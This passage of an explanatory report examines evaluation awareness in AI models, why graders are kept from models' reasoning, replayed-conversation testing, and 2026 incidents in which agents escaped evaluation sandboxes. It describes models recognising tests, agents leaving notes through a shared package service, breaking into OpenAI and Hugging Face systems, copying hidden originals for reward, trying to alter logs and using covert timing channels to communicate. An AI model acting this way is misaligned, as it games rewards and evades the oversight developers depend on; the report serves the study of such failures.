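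The change seemed to work at first. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot, which mentioned testing in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But the rate climbed during the rest of training and ended near Sonnet 4.5's level. Anthropic suspects that it had trained the model to reason carefully about the motives behind a request, and that this reasoning included the possibility that the request was a test. Testing only the early snapshot would have understated how often the released model mentions testing.

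Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested influenced behaviour noticeably less in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. When it suppressed the internal patterns related to this awareness in Opus 4.5, the model made fewer statements about testing, and misaligned behaviour in the automated audits rose modestly. Suppressing randomly chosen patterns had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the rise came from disturbing the model at all. Two of three honeypot scenarios showed no change, and blackmail increased slightly under some of the interventions. The comparison between the two models is inexact because Anthropic used somewhat different patterns and tests for each.

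*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a forum post that quotes the card accurately on these points, asks whether removing the honeypots was the only relevant change. Anthropic said its mitigation consisted only of removals, but Opus 4.5 is a different model with other new training material, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. It does suggest that leaving lookalike tests out of training may make a model's good behaviour depend less on recognising tests, even if the model mentions them as often.

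Later models continued to mention tests. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls the rate of such statements "significantly higher than in prior models". It also finds that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 refers to "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". A forum commentary, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that this model stated its awareness more often than Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos, although one auditing tool gave the opposite result and the company believed the tool was wrong.

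### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

A grader can only penalise what it can see, so a developer who wants to penalise a model for writing "this is probably a test" can't use the grader to penalise the same suspicion when the model leaves it unwritten.

Imagine that an agent faces a honeypot eight times and declines every time. In four attempts it writes that the scenario looks like a test, in two it recognises the test but doesn't write so, and in two it suspects nothing. A monitor that reads the reasoning reports awareness of 50%, when the true figure is 75%. Now the trainer gives a reward of 0 to attempts that mention testing and 1 to the others:

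| What happened | Attempts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the test and wrote so | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Recognised the test silently | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Suspected nothing | 2 | 1 | +1 |

GRPO reinforces recognising a test silently exactly as strongly as not recognising it. If training continues until the model stops remarking that it is being tested, and the other two outcomes keep their relative proportions, the monitor will show 0% while the model still recognises half the tests. The developer will have made the monitor useless and won't be able to tell from its readings.

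The same problem arises if the reward uses a reading of the model's activations, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn against rewarding either activations or written reasoning. They treat the written reasoning as a way to check other detection methods while models still write their metagaming down. A milder version of the problem occurs without any reward when a developer picks the checkpoint that remarks on testing least, since this also favours models that leave such thoughts unwritten.

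The drawback of this rule is that developers cannot directly correct reasoning they dislike in a model. They can still change the training data, as Anthropic did, or reward better actions.

Separation can also fail by accident. Anthropic has disclosed that graders could see the models' written reasoning in about 7.8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. If these models' reasoning shows no sign of a problem, that is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise have been. The disclosure doesn't establish that either model learned to hide anything, since the graders may still have scored mainly the result. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged the written reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior".

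OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders don't see its models' reasoning. Outsiders can't check this, but if it's true, the most direct training pressure on the reasoning is absent. Some indirect pressure probably remains, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the graded answer, so a habit rewarded in the answer may spread to the reasoning.

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning fully explains its answer. Anthropic saw unfaithful or deceptive reasoning on roughly 1% of the science and mathematics questions in Opus 4.5's training. Typically, the model reasoned confidently to one answer and then gave a different one. Anthropic thinks the model most likely recognised the question and recalled the expected answer.

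### Replaying real conversations

If artificial scenarios let a model recognise that it is being tested, evaluators can use real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses these rates to forecast how often each kind will occur after release.

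They compared this with older evaluations on GPT-5.2, using three measures of awareness:

| Measure | Older evaluations | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about oversight (metagaming) | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

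In the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations. The older evaluations were often recognisable as tests from simple format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Coding benchmarks and RL tasks contain many such requests.

The comparison is favourable, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations its predecessor partly wrote, and a capable model might notice the change of style. In the ChatGPT experiment, Williams and colleagues didn't measure awareness under those conditions.

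The forecasts were useful but uneven. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, the replays predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Where a comparison with OpenAI's older sets of difficult prompts was possible, the replays were right 92% of the time and the older sets 54%. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay system and the one that serves users, so this is partly another case of a score that depends on the software around the model.

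Agents pose a harder problem because their next step may depend on files, servers and databases that have changed since the original conversation. The team tried replaying OpenAI employees' coding sessions, with another model simulating the tool results. A judging model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original conversation, the code from the date of the session, a store of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

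The strongest objection is that ordinary traffic can miss rare failures and unusual situations. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. Ordinary users also rarely give a chatbot the chance to sabotage a laboratory's research. External evaluators don't have the private conversations at all. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection, instead, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which may still be good enough for a rough outside check.

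### The task can give the test away

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied the rare, high-stakes situations that a replay would miss. They wanted to know whether models recognise tests of these situations by the environment, such as fake-looking tool results, or by the task itself.

They began with real sessions in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They extracted the tasks from these sessions and reran them in a simulated environment that closely imitated Claude Code's tools and prompts. This gave them real tasks in a real environment and the same kind of tasks in an artificial one. A third set used the artificial environment but gave the agent opportunities to sabotage safety research at an AI company.

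When models had to say which of two transcripts came from a test, they could barely tell the first two sets apart. Most did worse than guessing, and the best, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The environment therefore contained few signs of a test. But all the models still identified the sabotage scenarios, and their explanations often cited the sensitive, high-stakes situation.

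Better simulation can't remove that cue. Few agents have yet had the opportunity to weaken safety research inside a laboratory, so a model given one has good reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion does no harm if the same task would also arouse it in real use, since the test would then still predict the model's behaviour. But real tasks may arouse less suspicion, because a model assisting with real research might reach the same opportunity after weeks of routine work, with nothing to set it apart.

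Souly and colleagues' procedure also has a problem similar to that of penalising remarks. When the agent mentions a test, the model that runs the simulation can rewind the conversation and try another approach. The final version will then contain fewer such remarks, but perhaps only because the simulator kept trying until the agent stopped making them. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the effect to be small with current models. They report results for all versions of a conversation as well as the last, so readers can see how much the rewinding matters.

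They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. They also found no statements about testing from GPT-5, but this is weak evidence because they couldn't read its reasoning.

### Training a model to act the same either way

The remaining approach is to assume that models will recognise tests and try to make that recognition harmless. In the earlier formula, the goal is to make b₁ equal to b₀, so that q no longer matters.

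*Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* proposes training models to help evaluators reach accurate beliefs about how they behave in real use. The experimenters fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about such cooperation, then compared the models' behaviour in test and deployment conditions. In five of seven settings, the training closed the gap in behaviour by 70–100%. In the other two, it did about as well as training on unrelated control documents or prompting the model to cooperate.

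The results for GPT-4.1-mini give the best evidence of cause. Its gap fell from 5% to 0% after training on the cooperation documents, stayed the same after control documents, and grew to 20% after documents that argued against cooperating. The content of the documents must therefore have mattered, not just the extra training. The increase to 20% also shows how easily training can push a model in the wrong direction.

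An experimenter can measure the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment only when the model believes it is in deployment. If a more capable model recognised both conditions as parts of an experiment, the measured gap would be zero however the model behaved with real users. The method could therefore look most successful on the models best at recognising tests.

Consistency training, a related idea, rewards a model for giving the same response whether or not the prompt contains a hint that it is a test. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* favours a form of this, arguing that a model should behave well in every situation without first working out which one it is in. A reply to the post objects that if the trainer also requires the same written reasoning, the model has to see the hint and then reason as if it hadn't. That would teach it to leave what it knows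 out of its reasoning, as penalising remarks about being tested would.

The same reply suggests rewarding only the final action, not the reasoning. The model could then write that it suspects a test without being penalised, provided it acted the same way whether or not it suspected one. Another commenter doubts that this would be enough, because a model that took every training example for a test would already act consistently on them. The training would then have nothing to correct, and the model's behaviour in a situation it believed to be real would remain untested.

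## What interviews and developers' reports show about practice

AI laboratories rarely disclose which environments they train on. Much of what outsiders know about the market for these environments comes from the 18 people whom Barber and Denain interviewed for their early 2026 post.

### What suppliers sell

Laboratories use the environments they buy mainly for RL, but also as benchmarks and as a source of successful attempts for a model to imitate in supervised training. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for RL were "perhaps 10-20x" those for benchmarking. The estimate covers requests, not tasks delivered or money spent.

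A request also doesn't determine how a laboratory will use the product. Suppliers can't always see what happens after delivery, and Barber and Denain expect uses to change as laboratories revise their training. A laboratory could buy an environment as a benchmark this year and train on it next year. One founder said that laboratories behind the frontier are more interested in supervised training, because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Supervised training can spoil a test faster than RL does, since its worked examples show the model the whole solution instead of only a numerical reward.

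Suppliers can sell an environment to one laboratory or to several. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, so a supplier has good reason to sell the same work more than once.

### Finding a test that no developer has trained on

Suppose a supplier builds a copy of an office chat application and sells it to three laboratories for RL. An evaluator pays the same supplier for 100 new tasks in that application and keeps them private. No model has seen the tasks, but models from the three laboratories would be working in a familiar environment, and the evaluator couldn't correct for that advantage without knowing which models had trained in the application.

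Exclusive rights are expensive. At the interviewees' usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, 500 tasks cost $100,000 to $1 million. If that price is for non-exclusive sales, exclusive rights would cost $400,000 to $5 million. An exclusive contract would also have to cover the simulated application and the grader, or the supplier could sell both, with different tasks, to another laboratory.

Evaluators can avoid suppliers by building their own environments, but laboratories also build their own. One founder had seen "substantially more in-housing" recently, partly because laboratories want to keep their training priorities confidential. If a laboratory has built a copy of Slack, an evaluator who builds another may never find out about the first. Evaluators can make sure that their tasks are new, but they have to take a developer's word that the model hasn't practised in a similar environment.

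The interviews don't show how often purchased environments end up in both training and tests. Barber and Denain don't explain how they chose the 18 people or, for most claims, how many agreed. Most of the people they quote are founders with environments to sell or researchers at newer, smaller laboratories, so the post reveals less about the largest developers. None of them describes how a laboratory keeps its purchased tests out of training. Barber and Denain expected the market to look quite different within a year.

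### What one run can leave for another

Training and evaluation can affect each other through shared services even when their tasks are entirely different. The best-documented case is at OpenAI, which explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used sandboxes for "certain training and evaluation datasets". According to OpenAI's technical report, one container service supplied both training and evaluation, and gave each run its own isolated containers. But many runs shared a package service, from which agents could install software, and a single credential for it.

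In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Agents had begun using the package service to pass messages between runs two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, needing only the shared credential to do so. The attempts were then no longer independent, even though each agent still had a separate container.

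Shared notes can badly distort a pass rate. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a task and makes eight attempts at the same time. If the attempts are independent, the expected pass rate is 5%. Now suppose the first successful agent posts its answer and the other seven copy it. The chance that at least one of the eight solves the task is:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Whenever that happens, all eight pass, so the expected pass rate rises to 34% even though the agent is no better at the task. Grading in a fresh sandbox wouldn't help, because the copied answer is correct. In training, if only some of the agents look for notes, those agents pass more often, so GRPO reinforces looking for notes.

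OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, which also cleared the messages. By 8 July, agents in the evaluations had found another way to leave notes there. OpenAI points out that the model behind these agents had trained while the first message board existed. Deleting the files couldn't remove anything the model had learned from using them. But OpenAI has no comparison with a model that trained without the board, and a capable agent might have thought of making one anyway.

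Difficult tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agent that wrote the first note in May was also working on a task it couldn't complete as intended. Checking that tasks are solvable therefore protects the shared systems as well as the score.

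### What training carried into the tests

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning and actions of the models involved, including records from training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface didn't allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

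This kind of probing increased during one of the training runs for the main model involved in the incident. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the probing and that this "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in the evaluations. OpenAI is right to be cautious, because a trend within one run doesn't establish its cause.

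Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on the effect of faulty environments. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real RL environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

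So training in faulty environments can cause dangerous behaviour in tests with quite different tasks. But all 80 environments in the experiment were faulty, while Anthropic flagged "over 10%" of its production training environments in a review that spring. The experiment doesn't show how much harm a smaller share of faulty environments would do. Anthropic's view that such faults contributed to its own incidents is still a hypothesis.

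How often these habits appear also depends on the harness. In experiments it describes as preliminary, OpenAI later repeated the type of evaluation involved in the incident and found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt from its products. This is reassuring for users of those products, but developers train and test many models in simpler research harnesses.

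### Keeping runs apart

Developers can separate running services by run or by purpose. Separating them by run stops two attempts from exchanging files, even within one evaluation. Separating them by purpose gives training and evaluation their own copies of a service, so a note left during training can't reach a test even if the barriers between runs fail.

| What developers keep apart | What this prevents | What OpenAI and Anthropic report |
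|---|---|---|
| Storage | Notes, answers and leftover files reaching another attempt | OpenAI already gave each run its own containers before the incident |
| Package services | One run writing something that another reads or installs | OpenAI removed the shared package service from its sandbox system; Anthropic retired some shared internal services |
| Credentials | One run using permissions meant for another | OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new runs; Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems |
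| Networks | Agents finding answers online or reaching other systems | OpenAI added independent network barriers; Anthropic's computing clusters block outbound traffic by default |
| Logs | An agent changing the record of its own actions | OpenAI saw agents try this, but found no attempt that altered the logs its graders and monitors use |

OpenAI and Anthropic say they sort their workloads mainly by risk. OpenAI, for example, requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines, in both training and evaluation. This protects both kinds of run, but a risky training run and a risky evaluation could still share a service. Neither company's account of its August changes describes a full set of separate services for training and another for evaluation.

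Training and evaluation can safely share some things. Both could use the same store of container images, if agents can't change it, without letting agents pass information between them. The danger comes from services that agents can write to, either directly or by causing the service to save something.

Staff should be able to search all training and evaluation logs together, but agents shouldn't be able to change them. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, other staff traced an alert to an evaluation that was using the board and decided not to stop it. Yet the leaders who handled the package service's failure in July didn't know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as missed warnings. If a company splits its logs between training and evaluation teams and nobody reads both, staff are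 more likely to miss such connections.

Separate virtual machines don't guarantee isolation either. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that when OpenAI later set agents to attack its defences, they found a way to communicate through the timing of a shared processor's memory. OpenAI responded by adding checks to its monitoring. Running the agents on separate physical machines would block this channel but give up savings like those DeepSeek gets from putting thousands of containers on one machine.

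### What separation costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research systems "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It doesn't quantify the delays, but staff had to decide for each workload whether it could safely resume. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. A job that needed 1,000 GPUs to generate rollouts would need roughly 200 more for monitoring, though this varies widely between jobs.

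Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. This effort began in April, before the summer's incidents, and covered security across the whole company, so only part of it went toward separating training and evaluation runs.

Some work has to be done twice because training and evaluation need different versions of the same safeguard. In its evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. For RL, it built a modified version meant to avoid teaching models to evade the classifier. Penalising a model for writing that it suspects a test carries a similar risk. Anthropic doesn't explain the modification, so outsiders can't judge whether it works.

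Developers who cut agents off from the internet also have to build a substitute. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains its frontier models on an "offline world", a saved copy of web pages where agents can search, browse and use applications. A saved web helps evaluators because every model gets the same pages and evaluators can remove any that contain answers. But developers have to keep it up to date, and agents trained on it get no practice with live sites that change while the agents work.

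OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". Any evaluations that still use it will put the agent in an unfamiliar environment. That may make the test more realistic, but it makes the score harder to compare with results from training.

### What stopped and what resumed

Several pauses in 2026 affected both training and evaluation:

| Developer | What stopped | What resumed |
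|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Frontier models on research clusters in runs that could execute code or use internet tools; later, two weeks of RL on models intended for release | Individual workloads as they met new requirements, with some still paused in late August |
| Anthropic, in the weeks before 31 August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones; higher-risk RL environments for several weeks | Both kinds of evaluation and most RL by 31 August, but not some high-risk environments |
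| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | RL training and internal inference on 1 October |

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI halted evaluation as well as training. OpenAI's announcement that it had resumed "internal inference" doesn't list evaluation separately. Evaluation is a form of inference, though, so most evaluations presumably resumed too. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its own attacking agents had found weaknesses, which the company then repaired.

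Training resumed under tighter conditions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier RL run. The company's October statement included large-scale attack tests in the case for allowing both training and evaluation to proceed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still favoured training frontier models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. According to Engadget, OpenAI hasn't said what improvements would justify restoring access.

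Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced whether the remaining RL environments had resumed by December. It told Axios that the pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In a later assessment, Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward bad behaviour, but that this work was far from finished.

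Separate systems might have limited the effects of OpenAI's July incident, because training and evaluation depended on the same sandbox service. Separation did not prevent the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. They took place in an outside company's evaluation environment, which was already separate from Anthropic's training systems, but someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic still paused some RL environments too. A model keeps the habits it learned in training when outside evaluators test it, and their sandbox may be weaker than the developer's.

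### How much outsiders have checked

Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves. Outside lawyers took part in OpenAI's response to the July incident, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company the same week its technical report came out. OpenAI therefore had reasons to choose its words carefully. Its admission that training rewarded cheating is more credible because it is embarrassing, but its claims about how well the new barriers work need independent testing.

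OpenAI has allowed some outside review. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, independently investigated the models' behaviour. In October, METR and Redwood reported that a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they hadn't verified the fixes. Anthropic said in August that it also planned an independent review with METR.
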